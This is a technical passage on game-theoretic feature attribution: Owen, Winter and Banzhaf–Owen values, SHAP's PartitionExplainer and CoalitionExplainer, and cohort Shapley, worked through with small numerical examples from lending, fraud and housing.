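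Some game theorists find additivity the least convincing of Owen's axioms. Khmelnitskaya and Yanovskaya call it a beautiful mathematical statement that expresses no fairness property. They prove that marginality, which requires a player's payoff to depend only on what that player adds to each subset, can replace both additivity and the null player property. A paper by He and colleagues keeps additivity but weakens symmetry between groups, so that it applies only when no member of either group adds anything without every member of the other. To compensate, it adds an axiom about pairs of games. Additivity seems worth keeping for feature attribution because it lets an analyst explain a random forest tree by tree. Both value functions are linear in the model, so the credits for an average of several models are the average of their credits.

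### Two other ways to divide the credit

The two-step Shapley value, which the economist Yoshio Kamijo proposed, makes the second round simpler. Write $\phi_{G_i}$ for the group's credit in the group game, and measure $v$ from the average prediction so that $v(\varnothing) = 0$. The credit of feature $j$ is then

$$\mathrm{TSh}_j = \phi_j(G_i, v) + \frac{1}{|G_i|}\bigl[\phi_{G_i} - v(G_i)\bigr],$$

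where $\phi_j(G_i, v)$ is the feature's Shapley value in a game that only the members of its own group play. Each feature keeps what it earns at home, and the members split equally whatever the group gains or loses by playing with the others. The shares still sum to $\phi_{G_i}$.

The equal split ignores which members were responsible for the gain. In the product example, the pair {1, 2} has no value without feature 3, so its whole credit of 1/2 is a gain from playing with others, and each copy gets 1/4. Feature 1 gets 1/4 even under the marginal value function, where it is a null player and deserves zero. The two value functions agree on the members' shares here only because the rule divides the gain without considering what each member contributed. In the income model, where all the credit arises inside the group, the marginal and conditional shares differ just as before.

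The Banzhaf–Owen value keeps the double sum of the Owen value and replaces both Shapley weights with equal ones:

$$\mathrm{BzOw}_j = \frac{1}{2^{m-1}} \cdot \frac{1}{2^{|G_i|-1}} \sum_{T \subseteq \mathcal{G} \setminus \{G_i\}} \; \sum_{K \subseteq G_i \setminus \{j\}} \bigl[v(T \cup K \cup \{j\}) - v(T \cup K)\bigr].$$

The Banzhaf–Owen value gives every permitted subset the same weight, whatever its size. It is not efficient, so the credits need not add up to the gap between the prediction and the average. The product example does not show this, because the Owen and Banzhaf–Owen weights are the same when there are at most two groups with at most two members each. With $k$ copies in the group, each copy gets $1/2^k$ under the conditional value function, so together they get $k/2^k$. That is 1/2 for two copies, 3/8 for three and about 0.01 for ten, whereas the Owen value still gives the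 ten copies 1/2. Under the Banzhaf–Owen value, the total credit for redundant features therefore shrinks as more copies are added, which the group game was meant to prevent.

| Rule | Conditional credits of 1, 2, 3 | Marginal credits of 1, 2, 3 | Property given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 1/6, 1/6, 2/3 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | shares match the group game |
| Owen | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | symmetry across groups |
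| Two-step Shapley | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | zero credit for null players |
| Banzhaf–Owen | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | efficiency |

Kamijo's rule is a poor choice for a lender that chose the marginal version in order to report only the features its model uses, because the lender could end up giving an unused feature as a reason for a refusal.

### Computing the shares

The exact Owen value of one feature has $2^{m-1} \times 2^{|G_i|-1}$ terms, where $m$ is the number of groups and $|G_i|$ is the size of the feature's group. For 50 features in five groups of ten, that is 8,192 terms per feature, compared with $2^{49}$ without grouping. The two-step Shapley value needs even fewer terms because its two calculations are separate, so their term counts add instead of multiplying. In this example, it needs 512 terms within the group and 16 between groups.

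Even with grouping, an Owen value can have too many terms to compute exactly. Kotsiopoulos, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Approximation of group explainers with coalition structure using Monte Carlo sampling*, give the example of 200 features in 30 groups. The Owen value of a feature in a group of seven would then have $2^{35}$ terms, or about 34 billion, and with the marginal value function each term requires an average over a background data set. They therefore estimate the value by random sampling.

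For feature $j$, their algorithm goes through the background cases one at a time and does the following for each:

1. Put the groups in random order and keep those that come before $j$'s group.
2. Put the members of $j$'s group in random order and keep those that come before $j$.
3. Build an artificial case that has the explained case's values for all the features kept so far and the background case's values for the rest.
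4. Run the model on this case, change feature $j$ to its value in the explained case, run the model again and record the difference.

The average of the differences estimates the marginal Owen value. Each draw samples the orderings and a background case together, so $n$ draws need on the order of $n$ model runs. Drawing the orderings first and then averaging over all $n$ background cases for each draw would need on the order of $n^2$ runs, and the errors of the two methods are of the same order. With 10,000 draws, explaining one case for the 200-feature model takes about 4 million model runs, which is feasible for a fast model.

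Kotsiopoulos and his co-authors prove that the estimate is unbiased and that its typical error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, provided the model's outputs on the artificial cases have finite variance. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many draws. If an analyst has only a small background set, the algorithm can draw from it repeatedly, but this brings the estimate closer only to the Owen value for that set. Only more data will reduce the gap between the set and the population. Kotsiopoulos and his co-authors also describe a faster version of the algorithm. It draws random sets of groups once and reuses them for every feature, with weights that adjust for the draws already containing that feature. It also sends the artificial cases to the model in large batches.

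Their tests used simulated data and logistic models small enough to compute exact values. The background set had 100 cases, and the number of draws ranged from 512 to 16,384, with 50 repetitions at each setting. One test of the Owen value had six features in three groups. Another increased the number of features from 6 to 18 by enlarging one correlated group from 2 features to 14. The error fell at the predicted rate in both tests. Adding features had little effect on the absolute error, but the error relative to the size of the credits rose slightly because the same total was spread over more features.

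These results support the mathematics more than the use of the method on large models, because nobody can compute the exact answer for 200 features to check the estimates against. The rise in relative error also matters. If a feature's contribution varies from draw to draw with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the typical error after 10,000 draws is 0.05 points. That is harmless for a group total but could reverse the order of two near-copies with almost equal shares.

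The algorithm covers only the marginal value function. Kotsiopoulos and his co-authors, who work at the lender Discover Financial Services, chose this function because financial regulators want to know how a particular model uses its inputs. An analyst who wants conditional Owen values still has to model the dependence between features within each group, even when the groups are independent and the marginal and conditional group totals are therefore the same.

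### Fraud signals from the same source

Naudot and colleagues illustrated the effect of grouping with a simple fraud classifier trained on synthetic data. The classifier uses signals such as the transaction amount, an odd hour, a location mismatch, a foreign IP address and the use of a VPN (a service that hides where a connection comes from). To explain predictions of account takeover, they grouped the location, IP and VPN signals, because all three describe a suspicious login. The Owen value, which divides credit between groups and then within them, gave the signals different credits from the ordinary Shapley value. When they treated the three login signals as one player, they could see the group's credit but not which signal it came from.

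As a made-up example of such a change, suppose a classifier raises its output from 0 to 1 when the amount is unusual and at least one of the three login signals is present, and the transaction being explained has all four. If an unknown signal counts as absent, the ordinary Shapley value assigns 3/4 to the amount and 1/12 to each login signal, because the amount gets the credit unless it enters first. With the login signals in one group, the Owen value assigns 1/2 to the amount and 1/6 to each login signal. Grouping doubles each login signal's credit, although the classifier and the transaction stay the same.

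Choosing Owen values over Shapley values can also change how features rank, as Naudot and his co-authors found for symptoms such as fever, cough and fatigue in a small disease classifier. Neither example has a known correct attribution, and no fraud analyst or doctor tried the explanations, so the examples are evidence that the choice of rule matters, but not that the Owen value is better.

They suggest an ordinary single-feature rule for finding the signals a model is most sensitive to, and the group game when only the total for a source of evidence matters. They recommend an Owen-style value when several signals belong to the same source and the explanation should reflect this while still crediting each signal. They also warn against comparing group scores across different groupings, because changing the groups changes the game.

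For decisions about a single feature, such as whether to remove it, they point to a leave-one-out score, which is the change in $v$ when that feature alone is missing from the full set. Among the rules they study, only this score is guaranteed to match the effect of removing the feature. In the product example, it is zero for feature 1 under both value functions, whereas the conditional Owen value is 1/4. But like LOCO, the score is also zero for feature 2 under the conditional value function, so an analyst who relied on it to remove both copies would lose all the model's information about one of its two factors.

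## Dividing credit down a tree of features

The Owen value handles one level of groups, but a group can contain smaller groups. A lender might pair missed payments with length of credit history, pair income with debt, and put both pairs in a financial group separate from details of the applicant's job and home. Owen raised this possibility in 1977. According to *Weighted Shapley hierarchy levels values* (Besner, 2018), Owen's example was a union in which some members also belong to the same clan and side with each other against the rest. Eyal Winter's *A Value for cooperative games with levels structure of cooperation* (1989) extended the idea to any number of levels.

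### The Winter value

The Winter value averages a feature's contribution over the orderings that keep every branch of a partition tree together. In these orderings, once one feature from a branch has entered, the rest of that branch must enter before any feature outside it.

With four features and the tree ((1,2),(3,4)), any feature can enter first, but its partner must come second. Either of the other two can come third, and the last place is then fixed. That leaves 4 × 2 = 8 of the 24 orderings: 1234, 1243, 2134, 2143, 3412, 3421, 4312 and 4321. The ordering 1324 is excluded because feature 3 separates 1 from 2. Counting splits gives the same result, since the tree has three splits with two possible orders each, and $2^3 = 8$. A binary tree, in which every split has two branches, has $d-1$ splits for $d$ features and so permits $2^{d-1}$ orderings.

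This tree has only one level of groups between the single features and the full set, so its Winter value is the Owen value for the two pairs. The tree (((1,2),3),4) has two such levels. It also permits eight orderings, whereas the Owen value with the groups {1,2,3} and {4} permits twelve, because feature 3 can then enter between 1 and 2.

Besner gives a formula that extends the one for the Owen value. As before, write the game as a sum of simple games with weights $\lambda_S$, each of which pays out only when all the features in $S$ are present. The weight then travels down the tree from the root, and at every split it divides equally among the branches that contain members of $S$:

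$$\mathrm{Wi}_j = \sum_{S \ni j} \lambda_S \prod_{q} \frac{1}{b_q(S)}.$$

Here $q$ runs over the splits on the path from the root to feature $j$, and $b_q(S)$ is the number of branches at split $q$ with at least one member of $S$. As with the Owen value, the credits in a branch add up to what the branch would get as a single player, but here at every level of the tree.

### How PartitionExplainer works

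The open-source SHAP library, which implements Lundberg and Lee's method and many variants, computes these values for binary trees with its PartitionExplainer class. The class requires a tree and a masker, which hides features from the model.

By default, SHAP's Partition masker builds the tree by clustering features by correlation. The distance between two features is one minus their correlation coefficient. The closest features join first, and clusters keep merging until one contains every feature. Two features with a strong negative correlation are therefore far apart, even though each predicts the other well. The analyst can choose another distance or supply a tree.

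The explainer then evaluates the model with all features masked and with none masked. At the root, it runs two more evaluations, one with only the left branch unmasked and one with only the right. From these four outputs, it computes the left branch's contribution with the right branch masked and with it unmasked, and averages the two. It does the same for the right branch. It then repeats the procedure inside each branch, once with the other branch masked and once with it unmasked.

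Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, write this recursion as a formula. Let $c_j(Q, T)$ be the credit of feature $j$ within branch $T$ when the features in $Q$ are already known. If $T$ splits into $T_1$, which contains $j$, and $T_2$, then

$$c_j(Q, T) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,c_j(Q, T_1) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,c_j(Q \cup T_2,\, T_1).$$

At a single feature, the credit is $v(Q \cup \{j\}) - v(Q)$. The calculation starts from $c_j(\varnothing, N)$.

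Suppose a made-up applicant has a predicted default probability of 30 percent, against an average of 10. The tree pairs missed payments with credit history, and income with debt. The explainer needs twelve evaluations:

| Known features | Expected prediction (%) |
|---|---|
| none | 10 |
| all four | 30 |
| payments, history | 14 |
| income, debt | 22 |
| payments | 17 |
| history | 7 |
| payments, income, debt | 33 |
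| history, income, debt | 19 |
| income | 18 |
| debt | 16 |
| payments, history, income | 24 |
| payments, history, debt | 22 |

At the root, payments and history together add 4 points when income and debt are absent (14 − 10) and 8 when they are present (30 − 22), so the pair gets the average, 6. Income and debt together add 12 points when payments and history are absent (22 − 10) and 16 when they are present (30 − 14), so they get 14.

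Inside the first pair, missed payments add 7 points when income and debt are absent, whether they enter before history (17 − 10) or after it (14 − 7). When income and debt are present, missed payments add 11 points in either order. Missed payments therefore get the average, 9 points, and the same calculation gives history −3. Income adds 8, 6, 10 and 8 points in its four situations, which average 8, and debt adds 6, 4, 8 and 6, which average 6. The four credits sum to the 20-point gap.

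The explainer skipped only the four of the sixteen subsets that contain exactly one feature from each pair. Eight of the twelve it evaluated still include one feature of a pair without the other.

### What a full run costs

According to SHAP's documentation, an exact run takes time quadratic in the number of features if the tree is balanced. Each step down the tree doubles both the number of branches and the number of situations in which the explainer visits each one, so the number of visits grows fourfold per level. Rashid and colleagues describe the growth as exponential, of order $4^d$ for a tree of depth $d$. This is the same result, because a balanced tree of depth $d$ has $M = 2^d$ features, and $4^d = M^2$.

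The exact count for such a tree is $\tfrac{2}{3}(M^2 + 2)$ evaluations, or 12 for four features, 44 for eight and 2,732 for 64. An ordinary Shapley value for 64 features takes $2^{64}$ evaluations. Each evaluation averages the model's output over a background data set, so with 100 background cases, explaining one prediction with 64 features using the tree takes about 273,000 model outputs.

The saving depends heavily on the shape of the tree. If every split separates one feature from all the rest, a full run takes $2^M$ evaluations, and the tree saves nothing. With eight features, that means 256 evaluations instead of 44. Correlation clustering does not guarantee a balanced tree, so an analyst should check the tree before relying on the quadratic figure.

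### When the budget runs out

PartitionExplainer has a default budget of 500 evaluations. A balanced tree with 26 features just fits, but a completely lopsided one with nine exceeds the budget. In an older public copy of SHAP's *_partition.py*, the explainer keeps a queue of branches it has yet to split and always takes the one with the largest remaining weighted difference in output. When the budget runs out, it leaves the remaining credit on the internal nodes of the tree. It then passes each node's leftover credit down in proportion to the number of features in each branch, so every feature under the node gets an equal share.

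This can badly distort the credits. With a budget of eight evaluations, the explainer would use two on the masked and unmasked runs, two at the root, and four on income and debt, because that pair has the larger differences. Income and debt would get their correct credits of 8 and 6. The other pair's 6 points would stay on its node and be split equally, so missed payments and credit history would get 3 each. Missed payments, which raised the applicant's risk most, would tie for last, and the long credit history, which lowered the risk, would appear to raise it.

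The queue makes this kind of mistake more likely. Features with large credits of opposite sign produce a small difference for their branch, so the explainer leaves that branch until late, even though an equal split is most wrong there. The explainer returns the credits left on internal nodes, so an analyst can check them before using the final figures.

An optional setting reduces the number of evaluations to $2M$ by examining each branch in only one situation, with the neighbouring branch either always absent or always present. However, interactions between branches then stay on internal nodes, and the final step divides them equally. In the product example, with the tree ((1,2),3) and marginal filling, the correct credits are 0 for feature 1, the unused copy, and 1/2 each for features 2 and 3. The code instead gives each feature 1/3 if the neighbour is always absent, and gives −1/3, 2/3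 and 2/3 if it is always present.

### The Exact and Permutation explainers

Two other explainers in the library accept the same tree and never leave credit on internal nodes. According to an older notebook, SHAP's *Partition explainer*, the library therefore prefers them for tabular data and uses PartitionExplainer by default only for text and images. Shared credit makes more sense for a patch of neighbouring pixels than for two columns of a loan application. According to the notebook, all three explainers give the same answer with an unlimited budget.

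The Exact explainer follows the same left and right branches and takes a plain average of each feature's contributions. An older copy of its code, SHAP's *_exact.py*, recommends it for trees with fewer than about 100 features that differ from the background. It stops with an error if the budget is below $M^2$, which is more than a balanced tree needs. But lopsided trees can pass this check and still exceed the budget. If a tree splits off 20 features one at a time, a budget of 400 passes, but the run takes about a million evaluations.

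The Permutation explainer samples orderings instead. It shuffles the features in a way that respects the tree, adds them one at a time, then repeats this in reverse order. According to SHAP's documentation, a single pass in both directions is exact if the model has no interactions among three or more features. The made-up applicant's figures fit such a model. Suppose the order is payments, history, income, debt. Missed payments add 7 points when they enter first and 11 when they enter last in the reverse order, so the average is again 9. This one pass gives all four credits with eight evaluations. With more complicated interactions, the analyst has to average over many random orderings, which leaves some sampling error.

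### What the masker does with absent features

None of these explainers uses the tree to choose values for the absent features. SHAP's documentation says the Partition masker integrates over a background data set, and its *API Reference* gives the same one-line description for the Independent masker, which uses no tree. The masker keeps the explained case's values for the known features and takes the others from each background case in turn. This produces one artificial case per background case, whatever the known values are, and the explainer averages the model's outputs over these artificial cases. A conditional calculation would have to select or reweight the background cases to match the known features.

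The value function is therefore marginal, and the tree only restricts the orderings. This reading is supported by a remark elsewhere in the documentation that PartitionExplainer returns the ordinary Shapley values for linear models. That is true for the marginal value function but not for the conditional one. In the earlier example, where the model adds A and B, and C is an unused copy, the conditional Shapley values are 2/3 each. Grouping B and C changes the values to 1 for A and 1/2 each for B and C.

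### Are correlations accounted for?

The documentation nevertheless claims that correlations are "accounted for" if the tree groups correlated features together. It uses this phrase in the narrow sense that a group's total credit does not depend on how the model behaves when the correlations inside the group are broken.

A small test shows what this covers. Let features 1 and 2 be exact copies, each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let feature 3 be independent of them with mean zero. Consider two models,

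$$g(x) = x_3\,[1 + 3(x_1 - x_2)^2], \qquad h(x) = x_3\,[1 + 2(x_1 - x_2)].$$

On every real case $x_1 = x_2$, so both models simply return $x_3$. They differ only at off-distribution points. For a case in which all three features are 1, the marginal credits are:

| Model | Orderings | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $g$ | all | −1 | −1 | 3 |
| $g$ | tree ((1,2),3) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
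| $h$ | all | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| $h$ | tree ((1,2),3) | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The conditional credits are 0, 0 and 1 for both models. For $g$, the tree removes a serious distortion by letting feature 3 enter only when both copies are known or both are absent. Without the tree, feature 3 sometimes enters between the two copies, when the model is evaluated on mismatched values that never occur in the data, and this triples feature 3's credit.

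The tree does not change the credits for $h$. The copies' credits sum to zero, so the claim about group totals holds, but the split of 1 and −1 comes entirely from impossible inputs. To divide credit inside the pair, the explainer must reveal one copy without the other, and the masker fills in the missing copy from other cases. Even the zeros for $g$ are averages of large contributions that happen to cancel.

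The two models respond differently because $g$ contains an interaction among all three features, while $h$ has only interactions between pairs. Exactly one split of a binary tree separates any two features, so an interaction between just two features is divided equally between them, as in the ordinary Shapley value. With the marginal value function, a tree can therefore change the credits only if the model has interactions among three or more features. A linear model has no interactions, so the tree can't change its credits. When the lender's retraining moves all the weight to stated income, verified income's credit still falls to zero, however closely the tree groups the two.

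This result may explain why Winter values closely followed ordinary Shapley values in Fulop's (2024) master's thesis, *Levels Structures for Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, which explained a boosted-tree model's house-price predictions for 100 California districts. Weak interactions among three or more features would be a better explanation than the one in SHAP's *Simple California Demo 2.0*. The demo attributes such closeness to the method measuring each feature's contribution both with all the others masked and with none of them masked, and claims that these two figures bound the attribution. That is not true in general, since for model $g$, feature 3 contributes 1 in both situations but has an ordinary Shapley value of 3. If weak interactions are the explanation, the agreement is evidence about the boosted-tree model and does not show that the tree of features handles correlation.

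Fulop also tested the tree against the attack by Slack and colleagues, which hides discrimination from marginal explanations. He used data on criminal defendants from Florida and a model whose decisions depended entirely on race. KernelExplainer, the library's version of Kernel SHAP, did not reveal the dependence on race. PartitionExplainer with a correlation tree revealed it but also gave large credits to other features, including random noise. A hand-built hierarchy gave smaller credits to the unrelated features. The results on German credit data were similar.

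These results suggest that restricting the orderings can expose some hidden behaviour. However, the masker still mixes values from different people, so the artificial cases may be unrealistic. An attacker who knew the tree could also train the model to recognise the cases the tree produces, and Fulop warns that the experiment does not guarantee robustness to other attacks.

### Owen values or Winter values?

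SHAP's documentation describes PartitionExplainer's output as Owen values. Fulop objected that the method computes a special case of Winter values, because it follows nested groups all the way down a binary tree. He suspects the confusion arose because game theorists often describe Winter values as recursive Owen values. Rashid and colleagues still use the term "Owen values" in 2026.

Fulop is right about the terminology, and the difference can affect the numbers. In the made-up fraud classifier, each of the three grouped login signals had an Owen value of 1/6. A binary tree cannot join three signals at once, so it has to join two of them first. If it joins location and IP address and then adds the VPN, location and IP address get 1/8 each and the VPN gets 1/4. The three signals are interchangeable, and the VPN gets twice as much credit only because the clustering joined it last. An analyst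 who reads "Owen values" in the documentation and expects equal treatment within the group would be misled.

### CoalitionExplainer

Fulop solved this with a second class, CoalitionExplainer, which accepts any hierarchy of features. The analyst writes the hierarchy as a nested dictionary, in which a group can have any number of members. When the three login signals are at the same level in one group, each gets 1/6.

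His algorithm lists every path from the root to a feature. At each level of the path, it considers all subsets of the neighbouring branches, assigns them Shapley weights, and combines the choices from all levels. It evaluates each distinct subset once and adds up the weighted contributions. A level with $K$ neighbours has on the order of $2^K$ combinations, so wide groups need a lot of computation. Fulop also notes that the method uses a lot of memory on long paths, cannot stop early and does not run in parallel. He considers PartitionExplainer more efficient for deep binary trees.

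The California notebook tests the new class on 99 districts with eight features. With no groups, the class reproduces the Exact explainer's Shapley values but takes 24.8 seconds, compared with 10.1 for the Exact explainer. With the correlation tree supplied as a dictionary, it reproduces PartitionExplainer's values in about 5 seconds. These are good tests of the code, but they don't show whether the explanations are useful.

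The notebook's two examples with custom hierarchies are less reliable because they pass the hierarchies to PartitionExplainer instead of CoalitionExplainer. In the older source code, PartitionExplainer takes its tree only from the masker and stores an extra argument as a default that it never uses. The current documentation describes a parameter for the tree, but the class's listed signature doesn't include one. Both examples therefore probably use the default correlation tree instead of the custom hierarchies, and an analyst who copies them might not notice.

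SHAP added CoalitionExplainer in version 0.48.0 in June 2025 and improved its tree building in version 0.49.0 that October. The latest full release in SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) is 0.52.0, from 28 May 2026. A later release candidate, 0.53.0rc0, moves the clustering, the masking and the sharing of leftover credit to C++ to improve performance. The API reference still does not list CoalitionExplainer, so users may not find it. The notebook runs it with the same Partition masker, so the value function stays marginal even when an expert designs the hierarchy.

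## Cohort Shapley: attribution from observed cases only

A partition tree restricts the order in which features enter, but the SHAP library still runs the model on artificial cases. Cohort Shapley uses none. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2020) proposed the method in *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* so that no explanation would depend on a prediction for a patient or a house that could not exist. Because it is hard to determine exactly which combinations of values are possible, they used only combinations that occur in the data. Their method is unrelated to the Owen value.

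### From similar cases to credits

The analyst first chooses a similarity rule for each feature, which decides whether another case is similar to the case being explained on that feature. For a feature with few possible values, such as sex, the natural rule is an exact match. Exact matches are rare for a number such as income, so an expert picks a margin, perhaps $5,000 either way, or sorts incomes into bands. The margin can also be relative, in which case one applicant can be similar to another without the reverse being true. For example, a 10 percent margin is $11,100 when the method explains an applicant earning $111,000, so an income of $100,000 counts as similar. When the method explains the applicant earning $100,000, the margin is only $10,000, so $111,000 does not count as similar.

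For each subset $S$ of the features, the cohort $C_S$ contains the observed cases that are similar to the explained case on every feature in $S$, whether or not they are similar on the others. If $S$ is empty, the cohort is the whole data set. It shrinks as features join $S$, but it never becomes empty, because the explained case is always similar to itself. The value function is the cohort's mean prediction minus the overall mean:

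$$v(S) = \frac{1}{|C_S|}\sum_{i \in C_S} f(x_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_i).$$

The ordinary Shapley formula then turns these values into credits. A feature gets a large credit if the mean prediction changes a lot when the cohort loses the cases that differ on that feature.

The credits add up to the final cohort's mean prediction minus the overall mean, which can differ from the gap between the explained case's prediction and the overall mean. Suppose an applicant has a predicted default probability of 30 percent, the overall mean is 10 percent, and two other applicants are similar on every feature, with predictions of 27 and 24 percent. The final cohort averages 27 percent, so the credits add up to 17 points instead of 20. With many features or narrow similarity margins, the final cohort usually contains only the explained case, so the credits add up to that case's full gap from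 the overall mean.

The calculation needs only the predictions for the observed cases, so an analyst can use it without running the model. It therefore works for proprietary models, and Mase and colleagues applied it to the COMPAS scores of criminal defendants. The analyst can also replace the predictions with the actual outcomes, or with the model's errors to find out which features are associated with large errors.

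For the same reason, two models that agree on every observed case always get the same cohort credits. The models $g$ and $h$ from the discussion of partition trees, which differ only on impossible inputs, would get the same explanations. Slack's attack would no longer change the explanations either, because it depends on the model behaving differently on synthetic cases. If two models' predictions differ by at most 1 percentage point on every observed case, their cohort means differ by at most 1 point and their credits by at most 2. A lender whose retrained model shifts weight from verified to stated income, but makes nearly the same predictions on the observed cases, would therefore see little change in its explanations.

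### An example with eight points

In their later overview, Mase and colleagues use a small data set with three features, each taking the value 0 or 1, in which each of the eight combinations occurs once. The model, $f_1(x) = x_1 - 2x_2$, ignores feature 3 and predicts 0 for the case to explain, $(0,0,0)$. They then remove the point $(1,1,0)$, as if that combination were impossible. The table lists the mean prediction of every cohort before and after the removal.

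| Known features | Mean with eight points | Mean with seven points |
|---|---|---|
| none | −1/2 | −3/7 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | −1/2 | −1/3 |
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 and 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| all three | 0 | 0 |

With eight points, feature 1 lowers the mean by 1/2 whenever it is added, feature 2 raises it by 1, and feature 3 never changes it, so their credits are −1/2, 1 and 0.

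Removing one point changes only two of the means, but every credit changes. Each feature enters first in two of the six orders, last in two, and second in the other two, once after each of its rivals. For feature 1 this gives

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{6}\left[2\left(-1+\tfrac{3}{7}\right) + \left(0-\tfrac{1}{2}\right) + \left(-1+\tfrac{1}{3}\right) + 2\left(0-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right] = -\tfrac{139}{252}.$$

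The same calculation gives 239/252 for feature 2. Feature 3 changes the mean only when it enters first, so

$$\phi_3 = \tfrac{1}{6}\cdot 2\left(-\tfrac{1}{3}+\tfrac{3}{7}\right) = \tfrac{8}{252}.$$

In decimals, the credits are −0.55, 0.95 and 0.03. Feature 3 now has a small positive credit, although the model ignores it. The missing point had $x_3 = 0$ and a below-average prediction of −1, so without it the cases with $x_3 = 0$ have a higher mean than the cases with $x_3 = 1$. A cohort that also requires $x_1 = 0$ or $x_2 = 0$ would have excluded the missing point anyway, so feature 3 makes no difference there.

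The calculation would be the same if $(1,1,0)$ were possible but hadn't been observed yet. So in a small sample, an unused feature can get some credit by chance. Mase and colleagues estimate this uncertainty with a Bayesian bootstrap, which repeatedly gives the observed cases random weights and records how much the credits vary.

Another model in the example is $f_2(x) = x_1 x_2 (1 - x_3)$, which equals 1 at the missing point $(1,1,0)$ and 0 at the seven remaining points, so all its cohort credits are 0. The marginal method gives a different answer because it evaluates the model at the missing point when it combines $x_3 = 0$ from the explained case with the other two values from $(1,1,1)$.

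| Model, with seven points | Method | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | cohort | −0.55 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| $f_1$ | marginal | −0.43 | 0.86 | 0 |
| $f_2$ | cohort | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $f_2$ | marginal | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0.05 |

For $f_1$, only the marginal method gives zero to the unused feature. For $f_2$, it explains a prediction that never varies in the data by using model behaviour that no real case could trigger. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether the explanation should be true to the model or true to the data.

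### A conditional attribution under another name

With exact matching, cohort Shapley is the conditional method applied to the observed data. Pick one of the $n$ cases at random, each with the same probability. Given that it matches the explained case on the features in $S$, it is equally likely to be any member of the cohort, so its expected prediction is the cohort mean:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr] = \frac{1}{|C_S|}\sum_{i \in C_S} f(x_i).$$

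Mase and colleagues state this equivalence. *Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness* (2021) describes cohort Shapley as concealing knowledge of a value of the explained case, whereas a marginal method replaces the value.

Sundararajan and Najmi described the exact-matching version at about the same time, to criticise it. Their procedure starts with all the data, takes the features in random order, and at each step deletes the cases that do not match. Exact matching gives all features equal credit when a case has no values in common with any other. To avoid this, they suggested keeping cases within a small fraction of a standard deviation on each feature. This is in effect a similarity rule, though they could not say how wide it should be.

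The method still belongs to the conditional family when similarity is defined by margins or bands. For any one explained case, a similarity rule turns each feature into a yes-or-no variable that records whether another case is similar. The cohort mean is the expected prediction given a yes for every feature in $S$. The rules change the information on which the method conditions. For example, it may condition on an applicant's income being within $5,000 of some figure rather than on the exact income.

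Cohort Shapley therefore gives the same answers as the conditional method on the earlier examples, including dilution and equal shares for a feature and its unused copy. Mase and colleagues consider the equal shares an advantage, because two identical features with identical similarity rules always get the same credit, whichever one the trained model relies on. They concede that the method is still subject to the catch-22 that Kumar and colleagues described. Conditional methods need a distribution for the features, and cohort Shapley uses the observed one, coarsened by the similarity rules.

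Cohort Shapley is therefore a conditional method, and it does not settle the choice between marginal and conditional attributions. It replaces the model that usually estimates the conditional distributions with rules that people can read. Mase and colleagues argue that this matters when someone's treatment is at stake, since that person can ask whom they were compared with. For the same reason, they object to the form of TreeSHAP that averages over the training cases in each leaf of a tree. Its cohorts are unions of leaves that the training algorithm formed by fitting the outcome, so nobody chose what "similar" means.

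### House prices in Boston

For their main illustration, Mase and colleagues (2020) used the Boston housing data, which give 13 features and the median house value for each of 506 areas. They fitted a boosted-tree model with XGBoost and explained its prediction for area 205. They counted another area as similar to area 205 on a feature if the two values differed by less than a tenth of the distance between that feature's 5th and 95th percentiles.

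For comparison, they used baseline Shapley, a marginal method that takes the values of absent features from a single reference point instead of averaging over many cases. Their reference point was the average of all the areas. The model predicted 28.38 for area 205 and 13.43 for the reference point, so the baseline credits add up to the difference, 14.95. The cohort credits instead add up to 28.38 minus the average prediction, so the two methods' feature rankings are easier to compare than the sizes of their credits.

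Baseline Shapley ranks the crime rate first and gives large credits to only two other features, the number of rooms and the share of residents with low social status. Cohort Shapley ranks crime among the least important features. Its leading features are the number of rooms, the share of land zoned for large lots, and the share of low-status residents.

Mase and colleagues trace the high baseline credit for crime to one artificial point, which combines the reference point's crime rate with characteristics of area 205 and lies far from every real area. The predicted price there is 14.17. If all the point's other values come from area 205, changing the crime rate alone would move the prediction by 14.21, nearly the whole gap. They believe the model is extrapolating badly there because its training data contained no such areas. This is plausible, but they did not test it, for example by refitting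 the model and checking whether its prediction at that point changes.

The low cohort credit for crime has a simpler cause. Most areas are similar to area 205 on crime, so restricting the cohort to them removes few areas and barely changes the mean. Restricting it to areas with a similar number of rooms removes many more. A common value tends to get a small cohort credit, even if the model responds strongly to the feature, because it does little to distinguish the area from the rest.

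Zoning gets credit because it is correlated with a feature the model does use, the share of low-status residents. The model uses zoning itself little, if at all, and baseline Shapley gives it zero. But areas with much land zoned for large lots rarely have a high share of low-status residents. Restricting the cohort to areas with similar zoning therefore also removes most of the areas where that share is high, and the mean price rises.

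Mase and colleagues picked area 205 because some of its artificial points would be far from real data. They note that many other areas also have such points and that they did not look for the most extreme one. Even so, a case picked for that reason cannot show how often baseline explanations go wrong.

They also tried to measure how common unrealistic points are. They called a point realistic if at least one observed area was similar to it on every feature, and drew artificial points by sampling each feature separately. At a distance threshold of 0.2, only about 13 percent of the artificial points were realistic, compared with more than 90 percent of real areas held out of the data. This comparison probably overstates the problem for attributions, because an artificial point in a marginal calculation mixes values from only two cases, the explained one and a background one, whereas these points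 can mix values from thirteen.

### Passengers on the Titanic

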